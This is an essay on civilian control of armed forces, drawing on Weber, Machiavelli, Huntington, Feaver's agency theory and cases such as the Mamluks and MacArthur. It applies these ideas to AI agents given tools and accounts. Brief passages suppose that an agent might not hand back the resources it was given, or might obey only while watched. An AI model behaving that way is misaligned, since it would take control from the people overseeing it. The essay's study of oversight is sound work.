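# Civilian control of armed forces and what it implies for delegating power to AI agents

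## What it means to hold armed force without owning it

Civilian control of the military means that the armed forces are subordinate to a political authority, which decides when, why and how far they use force. This seems odd because the armed forces have nearly all the weapons but take orders from people who have few. In *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, Blankshain (2020) describes the democratic version as a nested delegation, in which the public hands authority to a government and the government hands the work of providing security by force to a military.

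Political scientists describe civilian control of armed forces in terms borrowed from economics. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who often has better information and different aims. Generals and ministers rarely differ over whether to defend the country, but they often differ over how, and the generals know more about what the army is actually doing. Any principal can have these problems with an agent. But a shareholder who falls out with a manager can go to court, and the court can send the police, while a government that falls out with its army has nobody stronger to send. ACOUP's *The American Civil-Military Relationship*, an essay on a history blog, argues that laws and institutions therefore restrain armed people only as far as those people collectively agree to be restrained.

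### Possession and title

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber (1919) sorted states by whether the people who administer and fight for a ruler own the means of doing so. A feudal vassal owned them, since he paid for the government of his district himself and brought his own equipment and provisions to war. His lord's hold on him rested on personal faith and on being the source of the vassal's honour and right to his land. Over centuries, princes ended this arrangement by equipping armies from their own granaries and armouries and seizing the military means that others owned. Weber compared this to capitalist enterprise taking over from independent producers. In the state that results, no official owns the money he pays out or, in Weber's phrase, the "war machines he controls".

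A modern commander still has physical possession of the weapons, daily command of the people who use them, and expert information that civilians cannot easily check. He also has discretion, because orders cannot cover every situation, and before the telegraph that discretion could be enormous. In 1832 Captain John Downes of the US Navy went well beyond his orders when he burned Kuala Batu in Sumatra and killed hundreds of people. ACOUP notes that President Jackson criticised him only in private.

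The tanks a commander controls belong to the state. He cannot fund the force either; in the United States, Congress sets its size, equipment and organisation, and legislatures commonly grant the money for a limited period. He also does not choose the goals the force serves. *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington's classic work in the field, held that an officer must carry out a state decision even when it strongly conflicts with his military judgement. Civilian leaders can also remove him. Harry Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur, and Barack Obama asked for Stanley McChrystal's resignation after a magazine article showed McChrystal's command openly disparaging civilian leaders. Both generals left, and their successors took command of the troops.

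A state can lose the practical ability to remove a general while still owning the army. During the First World War, the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, was on terrible terms with his chief of staff, Sir William Robertson, and long found it politically impossible to remove him, though nobody doubted that the army belonged to the state.

In March 1783, Congress had legal authority over the Continental Army but little power to enforce it. The army was at Newburgh, New York, waiting for a peace treaty. Its pay had been irregular, and Congress had not acted on its promise to give the officers half-pay for life. Anonymous letters circulated in the camp, one of them threatening that the army would refuse to disband. A losing faction in Congress encouraged the agitation because it wanted a stronger central government. George Washington called his own meeting, appeared at it unexpectedly,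 and appealed to the officers' honour. They voted their confidence in Congress. The officers had all the physical force in the dispute, though it is not clear that any of them seriously planned to take power.

### Armies that belonged to their commanders

The separation Weber described is relatively recent. For much of European history, commanders owned some or all of the force they led, or their soldiers depended on them as if the commanders owned it.

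The armies of the late Roman Republic are the standard example of soldiers' dependence on their general. In the traditional account, Gaius Marius opened recruitment to citizens without property in 107 BC, the state made no provision for them on discharge, and they looked to their general for plunder and land. In 88 BC Sulla marched such an army on Rome. *Marius, Sulla, Pompey and the Fall of the Republic*, an online history of the period, explains that long campaigns bound the men to each other and to their leader, who could offer them land at the end, and that the old habit of changing generals frequently gave way to a demand for men with a proven record. The part about Marius is poorly supported. According to ACOUP's *The Marian Reforms Weren’t a Thing* (2023), the popular version has drifted a long way from the best scholarship, and other historians stress that the legions were still a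 citizen militia under an officer of the Republic, whose soldiers did not follow him automatically. The example is still useful after these corrections. No Roman general had legal title to a legion, but some were dangerous because their soldiers' future depended on their success.

Italian city-states went further and rented whole armies. *The golden age of mercenaries* (Leeson and Piano, 2020) describes the contract, the *condotta*, which gave the captains their name, *condottieri*, and usually ran for two to six months. One that Florence signed in 1363 required two captains to bring 1,000 horsemen, 800 of them well armed, on horses worth at least eight florins each, for 150 florins a month. City officials could enforce these terms by mustering the men every week or two to count heads and weapons. Captains also promised to report rival offers and to stay out of the enemy's pay, but they regularly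 broke both promises, because the only force that could have compelled them was the one they commanded. Between campaigns, many plundered the countryside of the city that had hired them. Milan fared worst. It hired Francesco Sforza to fight Venice, but after beating the Venetians at Caravaggio he allied with them against Milan, and in 1450 he made himself its duke.

In the Thirty Years War, colonels owned the regiments. At Jankow in Bohemia in 1645, a Swedish army of 15,000 cavalry and infantry fought an Imperial army of the same size. According to the historian David Parrott in *Armed Forces*, colonels had raised and maintained the regiments on both sides with their own funds or credit. Many of the men had served ten years or more, and the colonels regarded them as a long-term investment. Such contractors recovered their costs by force if necessary, even in the territory of the ruler who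 employed them.

Parrott argues in *The Business of War* that wholly state-run force is the anomaly, a preoccupation of European states from roughly 1760 to 1960, and that the low reputation of hired soldiers owes more to moral distaste and supposed common sense than to their record. Younger (2013), reviewing the book, accepts that there is no real reason to think mercenaries were especially treacherous. He is less sure that private ownership explains why the armies of the 1630s and 1640s fought well, since experience and discipline would explain it equally well, and he points out that the ruler was nearly always paying and in control. Parrott and Younger can both be right. Private ownership does not make a commander disloyal, but it leaves his employer with nothing to fall back on if he is.

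Britain allowed a milder form of private ownership of command until 1871. Infantry and cavalry officers bought their first rank and each promotion up to lieutenant-colonel, then sold their commissions when they retired. By the nineteenth century, about three quarters of the men who received commissions paid for them, according to Slater's essay on the campaign for reform. The official price of an infantry lieutenant-colonelcy in 1837 was £4,500, and Lord Cardigan paid £35,000 for command of a fashionable cavalry regiment. These officers owned their rank but not their regiment's weapons, yet even that weakened the chain of command. Woodall's *The Abolition of Purchase in the British Army* quotes a 1793 letter in which Major-General Sir James Craig complained that no young officer cared about his superiors' approval, because promotion depended on having a thousand pounds and not on pleasing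 them.

Defenders of purchase, chiefly the Duke of Wellington, thought it made the army safer because it brought in men of fortune who had a stake in the country and no reason to overturn an order that suited them. Slater largely agrees that this is why the system lasted two centuries. The government got a politically reliable class of officers but gave up much of its control over each of them. A royal warrant ended the practice from 1 November 1871, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament. The state then had to buy back the ranks under the *Regulation of the Forces Act 1871*, which entitled officers to compensation on retirement. One speaker in Hansard put the full cost at £12 million.

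### The guardianship dilemma

Niccolò Machiavelli gave an early statement of the problem in *The Prince*, where he argued that mercenary captains are dangerous to their employers whether or not they are able. An able captain will pursue his own greatness, by oppressing his employer or by oppressing others against his employer's wishes, and an incompetent one will ruin his employer by losing.

He then raised the objection that anyone with an army will behave this way, hired or not. He answered that a prince should command in person, and that a republic should send its own citizens, replace those who prove incompetent, and restrain the capable ones by law. This answer concedes most of the objection, because if capable citizens also need legal restraint, hiring is not the only source of the danger.

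A government whose generals are bound by law can retire one with a letter. Venice and Florence lacked that control and could remove their captains only by killing them. Venice's captain Carmagnola defeated the Duke of Milan and then lost interest in the war. The Venetians expected no more victories from him but dared not dismiss him for fear of losing what he had already won, so they executed him. Florence executed Paolo Vitelli in 1499 without any evidence against him, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Machiavelli's take on mercenaries*.

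A force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, a general problem known as the guardianship dilemma. In *The Civil-military Problematique*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (1996) describes the challenge as having a military that can do anything civilians ask but does only what they authorise. Later theorists have modelled the dilemma formally.

Fear of being overthrown affects whom rulers arm as well as how many. Leeson and Piano argue that Italian rulers hired mercenaries for two centuries, despite the mercenaries' reputation for looting and desertion, because they feared their own citizens more. Citizens would not loot or desert their home, but they cared who governed it and could use their arms to decide, as when militias threw out the rulers of Florence in 1250 and Genoa in 1257.

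In their model a ruler with wealth *w* picks *c*, the share of citizens in his army. A share *g* of citizens support him. Those who do not will depose him with probability *c*(1 − *g*), which leaves him with nothing. Mercenaries never try to depose him, but an army made up entirely of them would cost him a fraction *v* of his wealth. He therefore maximises

[1 − *c*(1 − *g*)] × *w*[1 − *v*(1 − *c*)].

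Suppose mercenaries would cost a ruler a quarter of what he has. In the model, he arms only citizens if at least 80 per cent of them support him, hires only mercenaries if two thirds or fewer do, and uses both in between. This fits the history of Venice, which was stable and kept its citizen forces after the mid-thirteenth century, and of Florence, which was unstable and gave them up. But the evidence is qualitative and covers only two cities. The model also assumes that hired captains never want the throne, which fits poorly with Francesco Sforza, a mercenary captain who became Duke of Milan.

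### Four ways for control to fail

The failure that gets most of the attention is the coup, an illegal attempt by the military or other members of the state apparatus to remove the sitting executive. The definition includes attempts by police chiefs and ministers as well as generals, but excludes popular uprisings and foreign invasions.

Quiet disobedience is much more common in established democracies and much harder to see. According to the historian Richard Kohn, whom Blankshain quotes, officers can frame the options so that only one looks sensible, predict nasty consequences, leak, lobby friends in Congress, or carry out a decision in a way that defeats its purpose. Little of this is illegal, and much of it looks to a minister exactly like honest expert advice.

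An army can also fail to defend the government that pays for it, either because it is too weak or because it refuses. Machiavelli gives the example of Sforza's father, who suddenly left the service of Queen Giovanna of Naples. This left her unarmed, and she had to turn to the King of Aragon to keep her kingdom. Rulers sometimes cause this kind of failure by denying resources to an army they fear.

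The remaining failure is obedience to a ruler who breaks the constitution. ACOUP argues that the German officer corps acquiesced as a single faction took over the state and destroyed its democracy, and then actively helped. Once that faction held office, helping it was not a coup under the definition above, because the sitting executive was giving the orders. But the executive is an agent of the public, and an army that obeys orders beyond the executive's authority is helping that agent take power from its principal.

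Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. An army too weak to seize power may also be too weak to defend the country. Officers trained to carry out every order promptly will not stall, but they would also be useful to a president who wanted to cancel an election.

### Why AI agents raise the same question

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or machines given to it. Much of its usefulness depends on what it is given. An agent that books a company's freight needs a payment account, one that repairs software needs permission to change the software, and one that runs a warehouse needs control of the robots. Its principal, the person or organization it acts for, wants it to use these things for the task but be unable to keep them afterwards or use them for anything else. The agent doesn't own them, because the law treats software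 as property rather than as an owner, and a general doesn't own his tanks either. In both cases the worry is that someone or something else has possession, does work the principal can't easily check, and might not hand everything back when told to. Generals usually do hand it back, but how much that should reassure us about AI agents depends on why generals do it.

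## The view that officers obey because their profession requires it

The best-known explanation of why generals obey civilian governments is that they are professionals who regard obedience as part of doing their job well. Samuel Huntington made this case in *The Soldier and the State*, and American officers still absorb it early in their careers. The political scientist Risa Brooks quotes William Rapp, a former commandant of the US Army War College, in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020). Rapp wrote that soldiers "have been raised on Huntingtonian logic".

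### Huntington's bargain

Huntington wanted an army that fought well and obeyed, and he thought one arrangement could produce both. He started from three things officers share with doctors and lawyers. The first is an expertise that takes years to learn, which for officers he called the "management of violence". The second is a responsibility to a client, in this case society, so officers may not use their skill for their own ends. The third is a corporate identity, because officers train together, enforce their own standards and see themselves as a body apart from laymen. He did not consider enlisted soldiers part of the profession.

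Officers of this kind have their own reasons to stay out of politics. Politics lies outside their expertise and splits the officer corps into factions, and military skill declines once a general's party matters more than his ability. Huntington concluded that civilians should offer a bargain, which he called objective control. Civilians decide when to fight and for what, leave officers alone to plan and run operations, and in return get an officer corps that is "politically sterile and neutral". Washington Examiner's *Democracy at Arms*, an essay on the book, quotes his central promise, that such a corps "stands ready to carry out the wishes of any civilian group" with legitimate authority.

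Huntington's argument depends mostly on the word "any". Under the alternative, subjective control, one civilian group secures the army's obedience by filling it with its own people or its own beliefs. The British purchase system worked roughly this way, since it kept command with men of property. When a different group takes office, it inherits an army loyal to its rivals. A recent American case looks similar. In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, the law professor Rosa Brooks (2025) describes how Donald Trump, within two months of returning to office, dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the head of the Coast Guard and the top military lawyers of three services, among others, and replaced them with officers he considered more loyal to his agenda. She concludes that civilians are most assuredly in control. But if those officers are loyal to Trump's agenda, the next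 president can't count on their obedience in the way Huntington promised.

Huntington's bargain also has an exception. An officer must carry out a policy he thinks mistaken. But if a statesman gives an order that is absurd by military standards and has no political implications, Huntington wrote, "the existence of professional standards justifies military disobedience". This is a strange exception in a theory of obedience, because someone has to decide whether an order is purely military, and in practice the person best placed to do so is the officer who doesn't want to carry it out.

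### Janowitz and the officer as citizen

The sociologist Morris Janowitz published the main rival account, *The Professional Soldier*, in 1960. He agreed that officers should keep out of party politics, but he thought other political roles were unavoidable and sometimes proper. In a world with nuclear weapons, almost any use of force was a political act. The Trebuchet's *Panel Remarks*, a comparison of the two books, explains that Janowitz wanted the officer corps to become a "constabulary force" and to be integrated with society, while Huntington argued for a degree of cultural isolation.

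On this account, officers obey because they share the values of the society they serve. Education and what Janowitz called military honour maintain those values. An army that grows too separate from civilians is a concern because its institutional needs may come to differ from society's.

Huntington, by contrast, thought officers had a distinct outlook, more conservative than that of civilians, that this was good for them, and that liberal America should learn from it. Atkinson (2023) finds it paradoxical that Huntington begins his book by asking officers to obey any legally legitimate regime and ends it by promising security and even redemption if the nations of the world adopt military values.

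If officers come to look down on civilians, Huntington's theory implies that they should keep obeying, since their obedience never depended on liking civilians, while Janowitz's implies that they should become less reliable. Risa Brooks's *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy* offers some evidence of such contempt, citing surveys in which a sizeable minority of officers rate military culture as more honest, loyal and hardworking than civilian society. In the United States this contempt has not led to a coup, which mildly supports Huntington, but nobody has shown that it has no effect on quieter forms of disobedience.

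Despite their differences, Huntington and Janowitz both think civilian control depends on the officer's own professional values. Their critics mainly doubt that those values lead him to obey the government.

### Professionals who serve the state against its government

The British political scientist Samuel Finer made the simplest objection in *The Man on Horseback* (1962). An officer may take professional pride in serving the state, the nation or the constitution, and see the government of the day as temporary and perhaps unworthy. The more seriously he takes his duty to the state, the readier he may be to protect it from its own ministers. Finer thought the government mattered more than the officers, and that the armed forces have little occasion to intervene where it works well.

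American officers sometimes reason the way Finer feared. Risa Brooks quotes Andrew Milburn, who argued that an officer's oath and code of ethics give him moral autonomy and oblige him to disobey an order likely to harm the nation, the military or his subordinates, unless its benefits clearly outweigh the harm. That would let a general overrule a president on almost anything. But loyalty to something above the government can also protect a democracy. On 12 January 2021, six days after a crowd stormed the Capitol, all the Joint Chiefs signed a memorandum that called the attack an assault on the constitutional process and affirmed that Joe Biden's inauguration would be constitutional. Rosa Brooks notes that the memorandum could be read as a rebuke to the sitting commander-in-chief, made in the name of the military's subordination to the Constitution.

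Huntington measured professionalism partly by the absence of political behaviour, which makes his claim that professional officers stay out of politics true by definition. A defender can dismiss any counterexample by saying that an officer who moves against a lawful government has stopped being a professional. Testing the claim requires a different measure of professionalism, such as years of schooling, full-time careers and promotion on merit.

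Brazil's officers scored well on measures like these, yet they took power in 1964 and kept it for two decades. The political scientist Alfred Stepan published an explanation in 1973, which *Origins of the “New Professionalism” of the Brazilian Military* (2018) summarises. Huntington had in mind an "old professionalism", in which officers prepare to fight foreign armies, a skill of little use in running a country. After the Second World War the Brazilian military turned to internal security, a doctrine that *A Doutrina da Segurança Nacional de Contenção na Guerra Fria* (Stephan, 2016) traces to the founding of the country's higher war college in 1949. Under this "new professionalism", more training made officers more political. If the enemy is a domestic revolution, then inflation, land reform and education are all security questions, and officers who study them for years may well conclude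 that they understand them better than the politicians do.

France had a similar experience. *Counterinsurgency, military education, and the erosion of apolitical professionalism* (2018) compares Brazil with the French army, whose officers fought insurgents in Indochina and Algeria. Jean Lartéguy's admiring novel *The Centurions* (1960) portrayed these veterans as a lonely band whose calling set them apart from their fellow citizens. In April 1961 a group of generals tried to seize power in Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria.

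Huntington has a better answer to Stepan than to Finer. He said the bargain works only if the army stays in a separate military sphere, and Brazil gave its army a job in the middle of domestic politics. So one can read Brazil as a case where the government ignored his condition and suffered for it. I think this is fair, but it makes the theory much narrower, because it no longer covers armies that fight insurgents or police their own populations, and armies do a lot of both. Small Wars Journal's *It's Time to Ditch Huntington* (2025) goes further and suggests that his attempt to separate war from politics helps explain why the United States has done so badly in long counterinsurgencies.

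### What apolitical officers leave out

Risa Brooks accepts that Huntington's norms give American officers a baseline of deference and nonpartisanship, but she argues that the norms also damage the advice civilians get and the oversight they can exercise.

Advice suffers because officers expect ministers to give them a clear goal, which they then turn into military options. Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said officers learn to start from a well-defined objective, draw up high-, medium- and low-risk plans, and pick the middle one. But elected leaders want to know what is possible and what it would cost before they settle on a goal. Officers who believe in two separate spheres tend to see this as civilian incompetence. During the 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan, Stanley McChrystal pressed for a large new deployment. Ten years later, he said that the war was the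 civilians' responsibility and that he, as a "technician", had needed the troops to meet his objectives. This left nobody clearly responsible for asking whether meeting those objectives would win the war.

In her later article, Brooks calls the result "strategic backfilling", in which a series of battles and campaigns takes the place of a strategy. She also points to India, where the scholar Anit Mukherjee found that civil servants firmly controlled the military but often dismissed its expertise, and that procurement, planning and operations suffered.

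An officer corps with its own sphere of authority comes to see outside inspection as interference, which weakens accountability. Surveys in 1998 and 2009 found that majorities of American officers thought military leaders should insist on which units to send abroad, rather than just give advice. The same attitude encourages the belief that the military can fix its own failings. Brooks argues that its record on sexual assault and abusive leadership suggests otherwise, and that serious reform has usually needed pressure from outside.

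Her third complaint is that officers who believe they are apolitical by definition don't notice when they act politically. In the late 1990s, 28 per cent of elite American veterans thought it appropriate for an officer to leave the service in protest at an order he considered unwise. By 2013 the figure was 63 per cent, and 23 per cent thought an officer should resist carrying out such an order even at the risk of a court-martial. A general who resigns in public can make a policy too politically damaging to pursue, though he may sincerely believe that he is only following his conscience.

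These figures should worry anyone who relies on the professional ethic alone, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because they measure what retired people approve of, and resigning is legal. Brooks herself observes that overt disobedience is rare in democratic militaries.

She proposes a narrower rule, that officers should stay out of elections and not campaign publicly for policies, but should study politics closely, including the enemy's politics and the level of public support at home. This is sensible for officers who advise a strong civilian government. It is hard to reconcile with Stepan's account, though, because Brazil's officers also studied politics closely but lacked civilians able to take their advice and overrule them.

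### The Mamluks

If upbringing can make soldiers loyal, it should have worked on the Mamluks. For almost a thousand years, Muslim rulers bought boys from outside their realms, many of them Turks from the steppe, converted them to Islam, and trained them as cavalry. A mamluk had no local family to favour and no inherited land. He owed his education and career to the master who bought him, and might call him "father". Modern military academies have far less control over their cadets.

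Slave soldiers were often loyal. History Today's *Masters and Mamluks* retells the historian al-Tabari's account of an episode in a civil war of 811–819. After a commander's army fled, he urged his slaves and freedmen to save themselves. They refused, cut the hamstrings of their own horses so they could not escape, and attacked on foot.

The army's obedience to its ruler failed completely in Egypt in 1250. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub, who had built up a mamluk regiment called the Bahriyya, died in November 1249 while fighting a crusade led by Louis IX of France. His inner circle hid his death and sent for his son Turanshah, who was living far away on the upper Tigris. The mamluks accepted Turanshah at first. The army then destroyed the crusaders and captured Louis, which should have made the new sultan secure.

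El-Merheb (2024), in *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate*, describes the events that led the mamluks to kill Turanshah. He gave the great offices to companions he had brought with him and dismissed his father's men. He broke a promise to grant Alexandria to Aqtay, the leader of the Bahriyya. When drunk, he reportedly sliced the tops off candles with his sword and shouted, "so I shall do to the Bahriyya". In early May 1250, after a banquet, a mamluk named Baybars attacked and wounded him. Turanshah announced that the Bahriyya had done it, and after that they could not safely let him live. They besieged him in a wooden tower and killed him as he ran for the Nile. A few religious scholars protested, "He is your master and son of your master!" The mamluks answered that he had meant to destroy them all.

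They then gave the throne to Shajar al-Durr, al-Salih Ayyub's widow, because "she was the wife of our master". The next year, they returned from a battle with one of the dead sultan's old enemies as their prisoner. As they passed the sultan's tomb, they called out to ask whether he could see his enemy now. So they still had some loyalty to him. Historians usually hold that a mamluk was loyal to the man who had bought and raised him and to the comrades who had grown up with him in the same household, so his loyalty did not extend to his master's son.

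The dynasty's rulers seem to have known this, and knowing it made the problem worse. Lev (2023), in *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah*, tells how al-Salih Ayyub lost his place as heir around 1230, after his father, Sultan al-Kamil, learned that he had been buying mamluks (between 400 and 1,000, depending on the account), which looked like raising his own army. Al-Kamil had earlier arrested ten commanders from his own father's mamluk corps because he suspected them of favouring his brother. When al-Salih Ayyub took Egypt in 1240, he persecuted a dead uncle's mamluks, although they had helped bring him to power, and gave their land revenues to his own mamluks. Each new ruler distrusted the soldiers he inherited and wanted to replace them with men who owed everything to him. By 1250 the Bahriyya had good reason to expect the same treatment.

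Lev is sceptical about even the narrower kind of loyalty. Before al-Salih Ayyub ruled Egypt, most of the mamluks he had at the time deserted him when he lost Damascus and was imprisoned. Lev thinks the chronicler Ibn Wasil portrayed the mamluks as the sultan's true heirs to justify their rule. Lev describes the regiments of the 1250s as closer to "rootless desperados". Mamluks were not always loyal to their comrades either. In 1254 Aybak, one of al-Salih Ayyub's mamluks and by then sultan, had his comrade Aqtay murdered.

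Husam al-Din, a free-born commander rather than a mamluk, had served al-Salih Ayyub for years and stayed loyal through a long and painful imprisonment by the sultan's rival. Turanshah, the sultan's heir, dismissed him too. During the coup Husam al-Din had cavalry nearby, but in one account he showed no enthusiasm for using it, and he later served the new regime. His loyalty did not pass to the heir, which suggests that slavery and a childhood in barracks were not the main reason the mamluks' loyalty didn't either. Personal loyalty is hard to pass on to an heir, especially one who threatens the people whose loyalty he needs.

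Huntington could fairly say that the Mamluks are the opposite of the officers in his theory, since they served a particular man rather than whoever held the office. But the case does show that intense training can make soldiers truly loyal to the wrong person or institution, and that it may not be clear where their loyalty lay until the ruler dies.

### Telling an ethic from prudence

An officer who obeys out of duty and one who obeys out of fear of punishment behave the same way most of the time. They behave differently when they could gain by disobeying and would be unlikely to be punished. If officers obey less as punishment becomes less likely, they were obeying out of prudence. If they keep obeying, especially under a new leader whom they neither chose nor like, they have probably internalised the duty to obey. Asking officers why they obey won't settle the question, because those who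 obey out of prudence also know the right answer. The same difficulty applies to AI models trained on written codes of conduct.

There are a few rough historical tests of this sort. When al-Salih Ayyub was powerless and could neither reward nor punish his mamluks, most of them left. The slaves in al-Tabari's story stayed with a beaten master even though they expected to die, so if the story is true, prudence can't explain their loyalty. At Newburgh in 1783, the Continental officers voted their confidence in Congress even though it could not have punished them. That vote is better evidence for an ethic than a century of peacetime obedience, although George Washington had appealed to the officers in person just before it, and some of their loyalty may have been to him.

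Cleaner tests of this view are rare because governments seldom stop monitoring their armies for long. Feaver counts the monitoring itself as evidence against Huntington. American politicians kept monitoring their professional officers throughout the Cold War, and the officers sometimes shirked anyway.

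## The view that officers obey because they are watched and can be punished

Feaver (2003) argues in *Armed Servants* that military obedience is never automatic. In his account, officers obey when they expect not to benefit from disobeying, which depends on how closely civilians watch them and how civilians respond when they find disobedience. He calls this agency theory because it adapts economists' work on principals and agents. He published an earlier version in 1998 to explain the friction between American civilians and officers after the Cold War.

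Feaver assumes an army that already sees itself as the government's agent, and asks whether it will do what the government wants on everyday matters such as budgets and strategy. He says little about coups, though he calls a coup the ultimate in shirking because the agent makes itself the principal.

### What counts as shirking

In Feaver's vocabulary, a military works when it does its best to carry out what civilians want and shirks when it does something else, so even a very busy military can be shirking. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, describes how the US Air Force was ordered to plan a bombing campaign that would slow a Soviet advance across Europe, but instead planned to bomb targets inside the Soviet Union because it preferred that kind of bombing.

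*Agency Theory*, an assessment of Feaver's book with African democracies in mind, lists what he thinks civilians want. They want the military to do what they asked, competently and with full effort. They also want to make the important decisions themselves, to decide which decisions to leave to officers, and to have officers avoid anything that weakens civilian authority in the long run. By this demanding standard, a general can win a battle and still shirk if the way he wins it leaves the president with less choice next time.

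Officers' advice is the hardest part of their work for civilians to monitor. A car owner who knows nothing about engines has to ask the mechanic what needs fixing, and the mechanic earns more from a bigger repair. Officers who dislike a proposed mission can likewise overstate what it would require. Feaver doesn't excuse this even when the officers are right about the policy. In a democracy, he writes, "civilians have the right to be wrong", and he would rather have officers faithfully carry out a foolish order than sabotage it.

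Feaver assumes that officers want three things: policies that don't waste their lives and give them overwhelming superiority in battle, freedom from civilian interference, and honour. The first two often conflict with what civilians want. Honour usually gives officers a reason to do what civilians want, and Feaver includes in it most of what Huntington called professionalism.

### The game

Feaver models the relationship as a game with three moves. Civilians choose whether to monitor the military intrusively or lightly. The military then works or shirks. If civilians discover shirking, they decide whether to punish it. Economists usually skip the last move by assuming that punishment follows automatically. Feaver's main addition is that punishment often doesn't follow when the shirker is an army, and that officers know this when they decide how to behave.

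Light monitoring includes screening officer candidates and relying on what political scientists call "fire alarms", outsiders such as journalists, think tanks and rival services who complain when something is wrong. "Police patrols", such as audits, compulsory reports and congressional hearings, are more intrusive. The most intrusive option is for civilians to take back a decision they had delegated, for instance by planning an operation themselves. Because officers value autonomy, civilians can also reward them for working by monitoring them less. On this view, Huntington's bargain is an incentive contract in which autonomy is the reward.

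Punishments range just as widely. Civilians can inspect more closely, cut budgets, force an officer to retire (sometimes at a lower rank, which costs him money) or try him in a military court. They can also punish him informally, by rebuking him in public or shutting him out of meetings. Feaver puts Stalin's purges of the 1930s, in which thousands of officers were shot, at the extreme end of the informal punishments. Nearly all the milder punishments depend on an officer wanting a career and a good reputation, which is one reason it is unclear how they would apply to AI agents.

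### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from Feaver. Suppose shirking gains the military *G* = 10 and the penalty for it is *P* = 50. Civilians detect shirking with probability *d*, and punish what they detect with probability *q*. The military works if

*d* × *q* × *P* > *G*.

Suppose the military gains 10 by shirking, and civilians punish half of the shirking they detect with a penalty of 50. If they detect shirking 30 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.5 × 50 = 7.5, which is less than 10, so the military shirks. If they detect it 50 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is 12.5 and the military works. The military stops shirking once the detection rate passes 40 per cent.

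| Situation | Gain from shirking | Detection | Punishment if detected | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light monitoring | 10 | 30% | 50% | 7.5 | Shirks |
| Intrusive monitoring | 10 | 50% | 50% | 12.5 | Works |
| Intrusive monitoring, wider gap in preferences | 15 | 50% | 50% | 12.5 | Shirks |
| Perfect detection, timid president | 10 | 100% | 10% | 5 | Shirks |

Monitoring also burdens civilians, because it takes staff and time and causes ill feeling. Suppose shirking does them 8 units of harm, and raising detection from 30 to 50 per cent would stop it. They will raise detection if the added burden is 3 units, but if it is 9, they are better off tolerating the shirking. The outcome therefore depends on how far the two sides' preferences differ, how burdensome monitoring is, and how likely punishment is.

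Under the formula, it seems civilians can make up for watching less by punishing more severely, provided they remain as likely to impose the penalty. Doubling the penalty to 100 would then make the military work even at 30 per cent detection. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, an economics article about firms, notes that the simplest models of crime also favour this approach, but that real firms still spend heavily on catching dishonest employees. With generals, one likely reason to keep monitoring is that *q* falls as *P* rises. A president who would readily keep a war hero out of meetings may be reluctant to put him on trial. If doubling the penalty halves the chance that anyone imposes it, the expected penalty is 7.5 again.

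### The Cold War and the 1990s

Huntington thought the United States could not stay secure through a long Cold War unless its society moved towards its officers' conservative values. The United States prevailed, but Feaver found that its society had become more liberal, with the civil rights movement, a larger welfare state and more rights protected by the courts. Officers became more political, and civilians habitually intruded on military matters. Owens (2003), in *Civilian Rumsfeld*, quotes Feaver's conclusion that by many of Huntington's own indicators "civilians did not adopt the objective control mechanism".

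Feaver explains the Cold War pattern with the three quantities in the model. Civilians and officers wanted quite different things, so officers were strongly tempted to shirk. But intrusive monitoring was relatively easy, and officers thought civilians would probably punish shirking, so they mostly did what civilians wanted.

This damages Huntington's prediction more than his account of motives, because it shows that the country did without his remedy but not that officers obeyed out of fear of punishment. Officers with a strong professional ethic would also have worked under intrusive monitoring, though they might have complained about it.

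The 1990s are a better test, because officers shirked more while civilians were, on Feaver's reading, still monitoring intrusively. The preferences of civilian and military leaders had moved further apart. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 had created a powerful chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of the most senior officers, and the chairman was Colin Powell, a popular general with good political instincts. The president and Congress no longer agreed on security policy. Bill Clinton's uneasy relationship with the military also made punishment unlikely. An article in Foreign Policy describes him in his first months as extremely reluctant to exercise control, for fear of senior officers' political clout. This case is close to the bottom row of the table, where civilians detect nearly all shirking but do not punish it.

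The change suggests that some of the officers' earlier obedience was prudence. But the gap in preferences also widened in those years, which would have produced more shirking even if officers had feared punishment as much as before. Evidence from one decade in one country can't separate the two effects.

### MacArthur and Powell

In 1951 Douglas MacArthur commanded the United Nations forces in Korea. President Truman wanted to keep the war limited, but MacArthur said publicly that he wanted to extend it to China. In April a congressman read out a letter in which MacArthur backed a wider war, and Truman dismissed him within days, even though MacArthur was a national hero and Truman was unpopular. Swain (2014), in *About Face*, adds that the main army field commanders almost unanimously resented Truman's aims in Korea. Many commanders therefore disagreed with Truman, but only MacArthur challenged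 him openly.

According to Owens, Feaver considers this dismissal critical in shaping what officers expected for the rest of the Cold War. It was a persuasive signal because it did Truman so much political harm. If an unpopular president would fire the country's most famous general, other generals had little reason to think themselves safe. But Truman suffered the harm at once, while much of the benefit went to his successors, which is a reason to expect presidents to punish less often than would be best for the presidency in the long run.

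Clinton came to office planning to let gay people serve openly in the armed forces. Powell, who was very popular after the Gulf War, used that popularity to oppose the plan in late 1992 and early 1993. Powell kept his job, and Clinton retreated to the compromise known as "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", which let gay people serve if they hid their sexuality.

Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compared the two episodes to work out when civilians punish officers. They chose these cases because they saw little doubt that both generals had been insubordinate. They concluded that punishment depends on how much the issue matters to the civilian and whether he has support within the military for punishing. Truman was trying to stop a war from spreading, and the Joint Chiefs agreed that MacArthur should go, whereas Clinton was defending one promise among many,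 and the Joint Chiefs opposed him.

Both conditions are plausible, but Bessner and Lorber derived them from the same two cases, so those cases can't also test them. They can't show which condition matters more either, because both conditions favoured Truman. The need for military support is the bigger problem for Feaver's theory, because it means a president's power to punish a general depends partly on what other generals think.

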